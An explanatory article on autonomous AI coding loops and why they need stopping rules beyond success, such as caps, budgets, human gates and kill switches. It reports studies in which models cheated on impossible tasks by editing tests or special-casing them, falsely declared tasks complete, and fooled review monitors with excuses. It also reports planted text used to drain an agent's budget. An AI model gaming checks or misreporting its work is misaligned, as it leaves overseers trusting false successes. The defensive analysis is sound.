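# Why autonomous AI loops need ways to stop other than success

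## What is a model-driven loop, and what can end it?

A model-driven loop is a program that repeatedly lets an AI model act, checks the result, and then either continues or stops. The best-known examples write software. A model such as Anthropic's Claude edits files and runs commands, an automatic test checks the outcome, and the program has the model try again if the test fails. The loop replaces a person who would otherwise read every answer and type the next instruction. Without that person, the program needs rules for when to stop, and a passing test can't be the only one, because on some tasks the test will never pass.

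Before language models, engineers working on self-managing computer systems arranged their programs as a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, as Macedo recounts in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026). When a language model handles the executing step, nobody fixes the sequence of actions in advance.

### The cycle and its parts

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it do things, a programmer gives it tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs for it, such as reading a file or searching through code. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building such programs, the program calls the model and checks whether the reply contains a tool request. If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool request.

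In an example from the toolkit's documentation, a user asks a model to look for security holes in a codebase. The model first requests a list of the files. It then opens the main application file, followed by the database module, where user input goes straight into database queries. It searches for calls to the faulty function, finds them in twelve places, and writes its report. No one set this order in advance; the model based each request on the results so far. Even a failed tool call doesn't have to end the loop, because the program passes the error message back and the model can try something else.

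At this point the model has stopped, but nobody has tested its work. An outer loop runs the whole inner cycle, tests the result, and runs the cycle again if the test fails. According to Macedo, the inner cycle comes with the agent software, while a person writes the outer loop and gives it a goal, a check and a stopping rule. Macedo argues that an outer loop is only worth writing if the result of one turn changes the next action, because otherwise a scheduled job would be enough.

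The outer loop has four parts. The worker is the model and its tools, which do the task. The checker is an automatic test of whether the work has succeeded. The controller is an ordinary program that starts the worker, runs the checker and decides whether to repeat the loop. The model keeps no memory between runs, so whatever carries over from one round to the next is stored state, usually files on disk. An attempt is one pass through the loop, in which the worker acts once, using as many tool calls as it needs, and the checker runs once.

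Some checkers are much more reliable than others. A test suite should give the same verdict on the same code every time, whereas a second model that scores the work against a list of criteria makes a subjective judgment. Macedo manually reviewed the fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and found that half relied mainly on a deterministic check, 22 percent on a model as judge, and one on a person. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* recommends using a second agent for code review, because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased by the first agent's reasoning.

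In its barest form the controller needs only three lines:

```
repeat:
    worker.act(task, state)
    if checker.passes(state): finish("success")
```

The last line is the success exit: the run ends because the checker passed the work. Nothing else here can end it.

### The Ralph loop

The most famous loop of this kind takes its name from Ralph Wiggum, a hapless schoolboy in *The Simpsons*. Geoffrey Huntley, an open-source developer who had turned to raising goats in rural Australia, came up with it in about May 2025, according to VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name*, out of frustration with coding agents that kept having to wait for a human. He showed it to a meetup of about fifteen people in June, as Dex recalls in *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), and published it in July in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. The program is one line of shell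 script:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The colon is a shell command that does nothing and always succeeds, so `while :` repeats without end. Each pass feeds the same file of instructions to a coding agent. When the agent exits, the shell starts a fresh one.

Each new agent starts with an empty context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Huntley worked with a window of about 170,000 tokens (word fragments) and found that results got worse as it filled, so he asked for one item of work per pass. Each agent continues the previous agent's work by reading the specifications, a to-do list named `fix_plan.md`, and the code. Huntley used this method to build a new programming language, CURSED.

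Huntley's one-liner is even simpler than the three lines of pseudocode. It has no checker, so it can't stop on success either. The worker runs the tests itself during each pass, because the prompt tells it to test whatever it has changed and save the change if the tests succeed. Huntley wrote that the technique works with any tool that "does not cap tool calls and usage". He ended runs himself. He watched the output, threw out the to-do list when it went off course, and, when he woke to code that no longer compiled, decided whether to reset it or write new prompts to rescue it.

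Dex used a Ralph loop in much the same way in August 2025, to make a messy web codebase follow a document of coding standards. He checked it after six hours, saw that the agent claimed to have finished, and stopped the loop by hand. He also repeats Huntley's term "overbaking" for what happens when nobody stops a loop in time and the agent starts adding things no one asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

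Later users added the missing checker and exits. Hernandez's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* gives a version, still only a handful of lines long, that runs a test script after each iteration and exits with a success code as soon as the script passes. If the script hasn't passed after thirty iterations, the loop exits with a failure code.

Anthropic released the technique in December 2025 as a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page lists 196,527 installs. A user starts it with a prompt, a completion phrase such as "DONE", and a maximum number of iterations, which is 10 in Anthropic's example.

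The plugin runs its loop from inside the session. Claude Code lets programmers attach scripts, or hooks, to fixed moments in its operation, and the plugin attaches one to the moment when Claude finishes a response. *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, an article in Chinese, goes through the script's 191 lines. In outline it works like this:

1. Claude finishes a response, and the session is about to end.
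2. The script reads a small state file, which holds the original prompt, the iteration count, the maximum and the completion phrase.
3. It searches the session's transcript for the completion phrase. If the phrase is there, or the count has reached the maximum, the script lets the session end.
4. Otherwise it blocks the exit, raises the count by one and feeds Claude the same prompt again. Claude's changes to the files remain in place.

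The script therefore looks for a phrase that the worker writes, so the worker declares its own success. The plugin's instructions forbid Claude to write the phrase when it is false, even if Claude believes the task is impossible. The forum post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes this passage and objects to it. If Claude obeys, a loop with an impossible task can stop automatically only by reaching the maximum, which is optional. According to a copy of the plugin's documentation on GitCode, there is no maximum by default, though the documentation recommends setting one as a safety net. Drupal's bug report *Ralph Loop has no completion condition* describes a loop that had to be cancelled by hand and proposes a default maximum of 3.

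Dex was disappointed with the plugin for a different reason. He saw the point of Ralph as splitting the work into small pieces, each with its own context window, rather than running forever, and a plugin that keeps one session going doesn't do that. Hernandez thinks both versions work, but that the shell loop is easier to understand when something breaks because everything it does is visible.

### Exits other than success

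A non-success exit is any rule that ends a run whether or not the work has passed. The usual kinds are these:

- An attempt cap is a fixed maximum number of attempts or model turns.
- A budget is a fixed maximum of money, tokens or tool calls for a run.
- A timer is a fixed maximum of elapsed time, for one attempt or for a whole run.
- A progress detector stops a run when recent attempts have not brought it closer to passing. Its no-progress window is the number of consecutive attempts without progress that it tolerates.
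- A human gate is a point at which the run waits for a person to approve, redirect or end it.
- A kill switch is a control by which an operator stops a run from outside at any moment.

Human gates and kill switches both involve a person but do different jobs, and Strands Agents has a separate mechanism for each. An interrupt pauses the agent for human input and lets it resume where it left off, while a cancellation ends the run, which can't then be resumed.

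With these exits added, the three-line controller grows to something like this:

```
attempts = 0; spent = 0; stale = 0; start = clock()
best = checker.score(state)

repeat:
    if attempts >= ATTEMPT_CAP:         stop("attempt cap")
    if spent >= BUDGET:                 stop("budget")
    if clock() - start >= TIME_LIMIT:   stop("timer")
    if stale >= NO_PROGRESS_WINDOW:     stop("no progress")

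    spent = spent + cost of worker.act(task, state)
    attempts = attempts + 1

    if checker.passes(state):
        if person_approves(state):  finish("success")
        else:                       stop("turned down at human gate")

    if checker.score(state) > best:
        best = checker.score(state); stale = 0
    else:
        stale = stale + 1
```

The score could be the number of tests that pass. The kill switch has no line of its own because the operator triggers it from outside the loop, for instance by ending the process.

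The controller is the program that drives the loop. Samuel's *Ralph Wiggum methodology*, the documentation of a small tool for running such loops, argues that the controller should count the iterations and return when it reaches the cap, and that the agent should have no way to override it. The tool's default limits are 20 iterations, 3 consecutive failed iterations, and 30 seconds per hook script. A limit is an effective bound if the controller enforces it on the repeating path itself, whatever the model outputs. A prompt asking the model to give up after twenty tries doesn't qualify, because it works only if the model complies.

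Each exit in the listing also gives its own reason for ending. Macedo wants every loop to finish in a named state (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted) so that nobody mistakes a run that used up its budget for one that finished its work. The handoff is the record that a stopped run leaves for the person or process that takes over.

### A running example

Suppose a team sets a coding loop to write the checkout module of an online shop. The worker has a written specification to follow, and the checker is a suite of tests that must all pass. One of the tests is wrong. The specification grants free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the test requires a delivery charge on an order of exactly $50, so no code can both follow the specification and pass this test. The other tests are correct, and the worker can pass them. The team has not noticed the contradiction.

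Each attempt costs about $2 and takes 5 minutes. The team has set these limits:

| Exit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Attempt cap | 12 attempts |
| Budget | $20 |
| Timer | 90 minutes for the whole run |
| No-progress window | 3 attempts |
| Human gate | A person must approve the merge, the step that adds the new code to the shop's main codebase |

The shop and its figures are invented for illustration, but the fault is realistic enough. While Huntley was building CURSED, his specification defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes. He noticed only after a month, when the contradiction had already wasted a lot of the loop's work. He remarks that it would have been easy to blame the tools.

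## Why might a loop that waits only for success never end?

Suppose the team with the checkout module removes every limit, so the loop stops only when the tests pass. The loop makes twelve attempts an hour at $2 each. If the team starts it at six on a Friday evening and comes back at nine on Monday morning, it will have made 756 attempts and spent $1,512. It will be no closer to passing, because the delivery test is still wrong.

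Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop, meaning a path through the program that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly actions with no effective limit. They point out that whether the path stays active can depend on what the model writes, what a tool returns, the state of an outside service, or text supplied by an attacker. The obstacle may therefore be outside the code that the worker is editing, and trying again helps only if the next attempt has a real chance of ending differently.

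### What can make a pass impossible

A loop that waits only for success may never end because its task is impossible. A specification can ask for two incompatible things, as Huntley's did for CURSED. A consistent task can also be impossible. If a web page must load within 50 milliseconds but has to wait for an outside service that takes 200, no code will meet the target. More attempts don't help in either case. Somebody has to change the task, and the worker usually has no authority to do that. Macedo also considers goals that are pure matters of judgment, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize, unsuitable for loops because no reproducible check exists to stop on.

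**The checker** may reject a correct answer. The checkout test is one example. Another would be a test that requires an exact error message when the specification only asks for some error message. A checker can also break. For example, a test script that can't open its test database may report a failure before it has looked at any code. The next attempt goes through the same faulty test and fails again.

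Sometimes a loop has no success condition. In the Ralph loop that Drupal's bug report describes, the settings had neither a completion phrase nor a maximum number of iterations, so nothing the worker produced could count as success. Changing the loop's "active" setting to false didn't stop it, because the script only checked whether the settings file existed. In one recorded session, the user had to cancel the loop three times and lost the accumulated context each time.

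The worker's surroundings may prevent success, for example if it needs a password that nobody gave it or a service that is down. Without the password, every attempt fails in the same way until a person supplies it. An outage can end by itself, and a later attempt may then pass, but retrying more often won't bring the service back sooner.

In the most expensive well-attested case, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software, each of which costs money) in less than an hour, or more than four a second. At roughly $3.30 a call, it ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and it disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes the case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy. According to Churchill (2026), in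 *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a retelling on a company blog, the agent was reconciling a financial services firm's ledger when it met a corrupted null, the marker that databases use for a missing value. The agent called a formatting tool to deal with the record, the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction to the same record.

The model may be unable to do the job even if the task is possible and the checker is fair. A page on the economics of AI agents from the Stevens Institute of Technology lists two familiar ways this happens. An agent can get stuck repeating an action that has already failed, or it can accumulate so much history that it loses the original instruction or runs out of room for more.

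A model that receives the same prompt and the same files will often come up with the same idea, even if that idea has already failed. A long history can also make late attempts worse than early ones, because models attend least to material deep inside a long context, as Macedo notes. The usual remedy for long histories is to start each attempt with an empty context, as Huntley did. But this can make repetition more likely, because the new agent has no record of the fixes the last one tried unless the last one wrote them down.

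Hou and colleagues found a loop of this kind in an open-source project called bisheng. The loop calls the model again as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, and each time it adds new messages to the history it sends back. Nothing in that stretch of code ends the loop if the model never stops requesting searches.

### Work that an attacker keeps supplying

An attacker might also keep a loop running on purpose. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who push an agent into expensive tool calls to waste resources and use up its owner's budget. They can do this without access to the program, by planting text in something the agent will read while doing its job.

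Trying again can't help when the work grows as the agent does it. Suppose a research task ends when the agent runs out of leads, but every source it reads contains five new ones. The agent starts with one lead on its list, and each lookup removes one and adds five, so after 100 lookups 401 leads are waiting. Even one new lead per lookup would keep the list from ever emptying.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, classes such attacks as "unbounded consumption". The term covers any language-model application that lacks proper controls on its resource use. According to SC Media, the risk rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list to sixth in the 2026 list, as agents grew more complex and people worried more about exhausted budgets. The list ranks concerns, so it doesn't show how many attacks have taken place.

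Forcepoint, a data security company, built a demonstration based on one of the scenarios in the OWASP list. A research assistant with no call budget and no limit on how deep it could follow leads encountered a poisoned source and made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. A second version, which had a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker (a rule that ends the run when the number of tasks suddenly jumps), made one call and spent $0.02.

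Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who wrote up the demonstration, told SC Media that the 500-call ceiling and the price of two cents a call were set for the demonstration. The $10 is one multiplied by the other, so a ceiling of 5,000 would have produced $100. Singh thinks a real attack could cost far more, since a poisoned source can return several new items per call. But the tool in the demonstration was simulated, and Forcepoint said it had not yet seen this particular attack in the real world. The protected agent also saved money by stopping after one tool call, which is too few to produce much of a research report. I'd treat the demonstration as a vendor's illustration of how the problem works, not as evidence of how large it is.

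### What runaway loops have cost

TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* (2026) reports Forcepoint's view that a badly configured automation or a long-running session is enough to run up costs by accident, with no attacker involved.

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own experience in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026). He had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, remotely on his home computer. After a glitch erased his chats, he asked it to revive an ambitious project, and it began to review the same data over and over. He was travelling in Europe with a poor connection and didn't check on it. His account automatically bought more credit, $5 at a time, and he had never set a limit on how often. When he got home in July 2026, he found that OpenAI had been charging him more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under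 $500. He got no refund.

Costs can also grow faster than the number of turns, because the program typically sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. In an OWASP example quoted by SC Media, the cost rises from about a tenth of a cent for the first turn to about 50 cents by turn 100. No single request is large enough to set off an alarm. The Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal relays a Reddit post by a developer who had Claude Code repeat a job every 30 minutes with no proper stopping condition. The service kept a temporary copy of the conversation, which was cheaper to reuse, for only five minutes, so each round reloaded about 800,000 tokens at the higher price, and the bill came to $6,000. The article also mentions thousands of requests a minute, which seems inconsistent with a half-hourly schedule, so the details may not be reliable.

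Other large sums rest on still weaker evidence:

- Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, tells of four agents that exchanged messages for eleven days while the monitoring looked healthy, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. Anhaia traces the story to a post on Medium that another site picked up in November 2025. It has circulated widely since, but a story doesn't become better attested by being repeated.
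- freeCodeCamp repeats that case in a tutorial and adds a runaway Claude Code session from July 2025, which it says cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. Such a wide range is a reason for caution.
- A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, claims that a research agent ran for over 92 hours after the screen had reported a failure, despite a spending cap of a few euros. Nobody has independently confirmed it.

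Not every surprise bill comes from a loop that can't succeed. Fortune (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, whose agent cost him $1,000 in one weekend. Mint explains that his account refilled automatically in steps of $1,000, and Jenkins attributed some of his spending to agents that drifted from the original task. An exit other than success would have limited his bill too, but his story doesn't show that the task was impossible.

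I'd rely on Albergotti's account and the Mandiant case, but their costs differ by a factor of a hundred. With so few cases, most of them chosen because the bill was startling, nobody can work out what a typical runaway loop costs. It is easier to see why people notice these loops late. Singh observes that security teams seldom watch the cloud bill and finance departments seldom look at how an agent works.

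### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model shows how a loop can do well on most tasks and still have no finite average length. Let s be the share of tasks that the loop can solve, and let p be the chance that any one attempt at a solvable task passes. A solvable run is still going after k failures with probability (1 − p)^k, and an unsolvable run is certain to be. Across all tasks, then:

```
P(still running after k failures) = s(1 − p)^k + (1 − s)
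```

The first part shrinks towards zero as k grows. The second part doesn't change, so the total never falls below 1 − s. Take s = 0.8 and p = 0.3, figures chosen only for illustration:

| Failures so far | Runs still going | Unsolvable share of those runs | Chance that the next attempt passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 33.4% | 59.8% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 89.8% | 3.0% |
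| 20 | 20.1% | 99.7% | 0.1% |

More than half of all runs finish within three attempts, but one in five never finishes. The expected length of a run is the sum of the second column over every possible number of failures. Each term is at least 0.2, so the sum grows without limit, and the expected length and cost are both infinite. A team that looked only at its completed runs wouldn't notice the problem, because those take 3.3 attempts on average.

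The model rests on four assumptions: every task is either solvable or hopeless, all solvable tasks are equally hard, each attempt is independent of the last, and the checker never passes an unsolvable task. "Solvable" means solvable by this worker with this checker in this environment. A task that a better worker could do still counts as hopeless if the current one will never do it.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers the 99.7 percent figure. Suppose that half of the solvable tasks pass with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1, which keeps the average at 0.3. After 20 failures, about 80 percent of the runs still going are on unsolvable tasks, and the rest are on hard tasks that would eventually pass. A long string of failures is therefore weaker evidence that a task is unsolvable than the table suggests, which affects when a loop should give up.

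Attempts aren't independent either. The value of p rises if a worker learns from its errors and falls if it repeats them. In both cases, the share of runs that never end stays at or above 1 − s, because learning can't help with a task that can't pass. Mistakes by the checker would lower that share. If it wrongly passed an unsolvable task once in every hundred attempts, those runs would end in a false accept after 100 attempts on average.

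### Why nobody can always tell in advance

Some hopeless tasks are easy to identify before starting. For example, anyone who compared the checkout specification with its tests could find the contradiction. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible loop, whether its task is hopeless.

The reason is a mathematical result about the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. If the prediction is "stops", the program runs forever; if it is "runs forever", the program stops. The predictor is wrong about this program either way, so a predictor that is always right can't exist.

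No method can predict, for every loop that waits for a pass, whether it will end. For any program, it is possible to build a loop whose checker runs that program for one more step after each attempt and passes when the program has finished. This loop ends if and only if the program does. A method that worked for every loop would therefore also predict whether any given program stops, which Turing's result rules out.

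Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, and real computers don't have that. In practice there are more ordinary obstacles. The outcome of a model-driven loop depends on the model's partly random choices and on services that other people run, and neither is visible in the loop's code. Hou and colleagues leave one kind of failure out of their study for a related reason: a loop may keep acting without getting anywhere, and their tool can't infer that from the source code alone. The tool looks for something easier to find, namely whether an effective bound covers the repeating path. (Real projects do sometimes lack one.)

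A controller that allows at most twelve attempts will stop whether the task is easy, hard or impossible, provided that each attempt also ends. It will sometimes cut off a run that would have passed on the thirteenth attempt, but the team can decide that the checkout module is worth $20 of attempts without knowing whether the tests can pass.

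## What happens to success when it is the only way out?

The weekend run of the checkout module could also end with every test passing. Because the delivery test is wrong, the worker could only make it pass by changing the test or breaking the specification, and the controller would record a success either way. If nobody read the code, the first person to notice might be a customer charged for delivery on a $50 order.

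If the worker can't pass a task honestly and success is the only exit, the run either goes on forever or ends in a false accept, where wrong work is passed. A false accept can happen because the worker decides for itself that it has finished or gets around the check, or because a weak checker is given so many wrong attempts that it eventually passes one.

### When the worker decides that it has finished

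Some loops have no separate checker and rely on the worker to report that it has finished, as the Ralph plugin does when it looks for a completion phrase. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites an open-source harness, the software that runs a model's tools and its loop, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness gives one fixed objective to a series of fresh workers, up to a maximum number of rounds. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

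DeepSeek discloses this limitation in four of the harness's package documents and in the guidance that the model receives with every request. The harness checks where a declaration comes from and rejects it unless it carries either fresh human input or the correct round of the current goal. This check restricts who may declare the goal finished but doesn't verify that the goal is finished. DeepSeek describes the harness as a developer preview, so the design may change.

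Other programs infer completion from the wording of a reply. *Loop Engineering* (Hightower, 2026) describes an open-source program called agent-loop, which ends a run when a reply contains a phrase such as "task complete", or when it is under 100 characters and requests no tools. "I can't continue without the database password" meets the second condition, so the program would treat a blocked worker as a finished one. Hightower calls the general problem false completeness. His examples include code full of placeholders and reports with sections marked "TODO". He considers it worse than a runaway bill because the run appears to have ended normally.

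Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a second model to decide when the worker can stop. According to FlowMCP's *Harness and `/goal`*, a third-party guide, this evaluator reads the conversation to judge whether the goal's condition holds, but it can't open files or run tests. Unless the conversation includes output from a real test run, the evaluator has only the worker's claim that the tests pass.

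*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models detect when they have finished a task, using 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The models received only a first-person camera image, with no feedback on whether an action had worked. They had to end each task with a report, which a program compared with the true state of the house. Each model received one score for reaching the goal and a second, stricter score for reaching it and reporting it correctly.

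Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 percent of tasks. On the stricter score, they got 37.1 and 17.4 percent. InternVL often reached the goal and then carried on without reporting it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the 19.7-point gap partly to false claims of success. But a model that falsely claims success scores zero on both measures, so such claims can't widen the gap. Chen and colleagues counted false reports separately and found them prominent in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4. In a loop that relies on the worker to declare success, a worker that doesn't notice it has finished wastes further attempts and may spoil good work, whereas a false claim ends the run with the work undone.

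These percentages don't carry over to coding, where the worker can read error messages and run tests. The best model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also lost only 1.3 points between the two scores. When Chen and colleagues told the models whether each action had worked, the models reached more goals, but reporting improved only in models whose reports already tracked the state of the house.

### When the worker gets around the check

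A separate test suite prevents a worker from finishing just by declaring success. But a worker that can't pass the tests honestly may still find another way to make them pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied this by giving models deliberately impossible coding tasks.

The researchers made two impossible versions of each task in a set of repair tasks from real software projects and harder-than-average single-function programming problems. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, as in the checkout module. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the repair tasks, the researchers discarded any version whose tests either the known correct solution or the unrepaired code could pass. After these checks, 349 repair tasks remained, alongside 103 single-function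 problems.

Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Since a model could pass only by violating the specification, they counted every pass as cheating, regardless of what the model intended.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off repair tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off single-function problems. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that recognised a test and behaved differently for it, or that interfered with how the test compared answers. The researchers then varied the set-up, with these results on the conflicting versions:

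| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, single functions | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, repair tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models, repair tasks | 33% | 38% |
| An option to stop and flag the problem | GPT-5, repair tasks | 54% | 9% |
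| An option to stop and flag the problem | o3, repair tasks | 49% | 12% |

The extra submissions also raised the models' success on the original, solvable repair tasks from 80 to 83 percent, slightly less than they raised cheating.

The option to stop, a non-success exit, had the largest effect on the repair tasks. Before the researchers added it, the strict instructions already told the models to stop when they found a faulty test, but stopping had no effect on the program, which kept reporting failures and waiting for another submission. The option let a model end the run at once by submitting a set phrase that asked for human intervention. The researchers also told the models when to use the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the exit rather than the new instruction.

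It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Performance on the possible tasks also fell slightly. Because it works only if the model uses it, it can't replace an attempt cap.

Even a modest number of impossible tasks can lead a loop to record false successes. In the earlier illustration, 80 percent of tasks are solvable. If the worker completes all of those correctly and passes 54 percent of the impossible ones by cheating, about 12 percent of all recorded successes are wrong. At a cheating rate of 9 percent, the figure is about 2 percent. Real impossible tasks won't all resemble the ones in the experiment, but the calculation shows why a high completion rate isn't enough to establish that the work is correct.

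A team also cannot count on catching the cheating afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the records of cheating runs, the models detected 86 to 89 percent of cases on the single-function problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the repair tasks. In one missed case, the worker had justified code that contradicted its task as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

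All eight tested models date from 2025, so current models may cheat at different rates. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

### When a weak checker gets many chances

A worker can cause a false accept without any trickery, by trying one wrong solution after another until one has a flaw that the checker can't detect.

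Let a be the chance that the checker passes a wrong attempt. It then rejects a wrong attempt with probability 1 − a. If the attempts are independent, it rejects k wrong attempts in a row with probability (1 − a)^k, and so:

```
P(at least one false accept in k wrong attempts) = 1 − (1 − a)^k
```

Here is the formula with two rates from Bhardwaj and colleagues:

| Wrong attempts | a = 1.8% | a = 23.3% |
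|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 54.9% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 83.7% | over 99.9% |

As k grows, the result approaches 100 percent for any a above zero. Even at the lower rate, a false accept would be almost certain over the 756 attempts of the weekend run.

On a solvable task, a correct attempt may come before a false accept. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability p, that correct work always passes, and that incorrect work passes with probability a. The share of runs that end in a false accept is then (1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a). With p = 0.3, that share is 4 percent at the lower false-accept rate and 35 percent at the higher one. With p = 0, it is 100 percent at either rate, because no attempt can be correct.

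#### Where the two rates come from

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a catalogue of 69 loops for jobs such as reconciling accounts and checking contracts. To test the loops' checkers, they took work that a checker had accepted, damaged it, and recorded whether the checker rejected the damaged version, which software testers call a mutant. A program made 171 mutants, for example by emptying a file. Five AI agents made another 38 after reading what each loop was for, but without seeing its checker.

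None of these 209 mutants passed, though the true pass rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The result is also less impressive than it looks, because the same methods had already exposed faults in the checkers, which the researchers repaired before the final count.

They then left the checkers unchanged and tried a new kind of damage that removed a file's content but kept its structure. Of 60 mutants, 14 passed (23.3 percent, with a confidence interval of 14.4 to 35.4 percent). One was a data-processing agreement with all its clause headings but no text under them. The first mechanical mutants did not expose this weakness because they removed the headings too.

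The researchers tested checkers from their own software and warn that the rates apply only to those checkers. The jump from zero to 23.3 percent is more informative than either figure because it shows that a checker that catches every fault its developers have thought of may still miss many others.

#### Why the formula is only an illustration

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of a false accept, which isn't true of a fixed checker. A deterministic test either always misses a particular defect or always catches it, so a worker that submits the same wrong answer ten times has the same chance of a false accept as one that submits it once. The 23.3 percent is also an average over many checkers and kinds of damage, so it may combine checkers that almost never fail with others that always fail on one type of error.

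The impossible coding tasks give a rough idea of how far off the assumption of independence can be. With a single submission, the models cheated on 33 percent of the conflicting repair tasks. If each of ten submissions had been an independent chance to cheat, the rate would have risen to 98 percent, but Zhong and colleagues measured 38 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because cheating is different from an innocent checker error and the models could already run the tests before their first submission. But it is a good reason not to expect 93 percent in practice.

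The formula can also give too low a result. A worker can learn something from each rejection about what the checker looks for, and may get better at satisfying the checker without getting better at the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest measuring whether a rises from one attempt to the next, but haven't done so. They also point out that a record of success looks the same whether the loop allowed one attempt or ten, although a success when ten were allowed may deserve less trust. Anyone judging a pass should therefore know how many failures came before it.

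### Checks that pass when the work is missing

Some false accepts can happen on the first attempt. In one loop in the catalogue, a worker had to repair a set of accounts, and the checker tested whether debits equaled credits and every transaction had a category. The worker could have passed by deleting every transaction, because an empty ledger has zero debits, zero credits and no uncategorized transactions.

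The prompt forbade deleting rows, but the checker didn't test for it, so the rule worked only if the model complied.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call such a check vacuous, meaning that it passes when the thing it was supposed to examine is missing. The checkout module could have the same problem. If the controller checks only whether any test has failed, a worker that deletes all the tests will pass.

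The missing material can be harder to spot. Another checker, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched the document only for citations that used the names of law reports listed in a reference file. It missed an invented citation to a report that wasn't in the file, so it passed the document.

The researchers found 47 defects of this general kind in checkers that had passed review and shipped. In 20 of them, the checker accepted damaged work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 more, the checker reported that it couldn't run when it should have rejected the work, and in the other 2 it rejected work that was fine.

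They also found 14 tests with the same weakness among the 2,811 for their own software. Three of these were security tests that still passed after the researchers disabled the features they were meant to check. One of the 14 had been written that day by someone who had spent the day fixing the same mistake elsewhere.

The remedy is to check that the work exists before checking its quality. The accounts checker now keeps a list of the original transactions and rejects a ledger if any is missing. Somebody still has to decide how much work must be present, and too strict a requirement will reject legitimate work.

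### Would a better checker be enough?

Better checkers reduce false accepts, so one could take all of this as an argument for them rather than for more exits. Zhong and colleagues cut cheating to almost nothing by hiding the tests from the models, but performance on the possible tasks also fell. Making the tests read-only kept that performance up and stopped the models from editing the tests, but some models still wrote code to suit particular tests.

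But a better checker can't make an impossible task possible, and if success remains the only exit, a better checker makes the run longer. Under the same assumption of independent attempts, a checker that passes 1.8 percent of wrong attempts would end the checkout loop after 56 attempts on average, at a cost of about $111. If the team reduced that rate to 0.1 percent, the loop would take 1,000 attempts on average, which would cost $2,000 and last nearly three and a half days, and with a perfect checker it would never end.

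Making a checker stricter can also create impossible tasks, because a checker that rejects correct work leaves the worker with no honest way to pass. Developers may find this mistake harder to see than letting bad work through. Bhardwaj and colleagues found six checker defects by hand before they built their mutants. Four let bad work through, and the developers had documented three of those. The other two rejected good work, and the developers had documented neither. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern is plausible because developers tend to think about errors they might miss rather than legitimate work they haven't imagined.

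One of the researchers' own experiments shows how a good checker handles a task that can't pass. They ran four coding agents on the same four loops, with a cap of four attempts. In the first run, three agents passed every loop on the first attempt, while the fourth failed every loop.

The fault was in the set-up, which had denied the fourth agent permission to write files. The agent also didn't treat the loop's folder as its workspace. In a direct test, it put a file in a folder of its own and reported "Created and verified". The checker looked in the correct folder, found nothing new, and rejected the work each time until the cap ended the run. A loop that relied on the agent's report could have recorded a success. With the same checker and no cap, the agent would have kept failing until somebody noticed.

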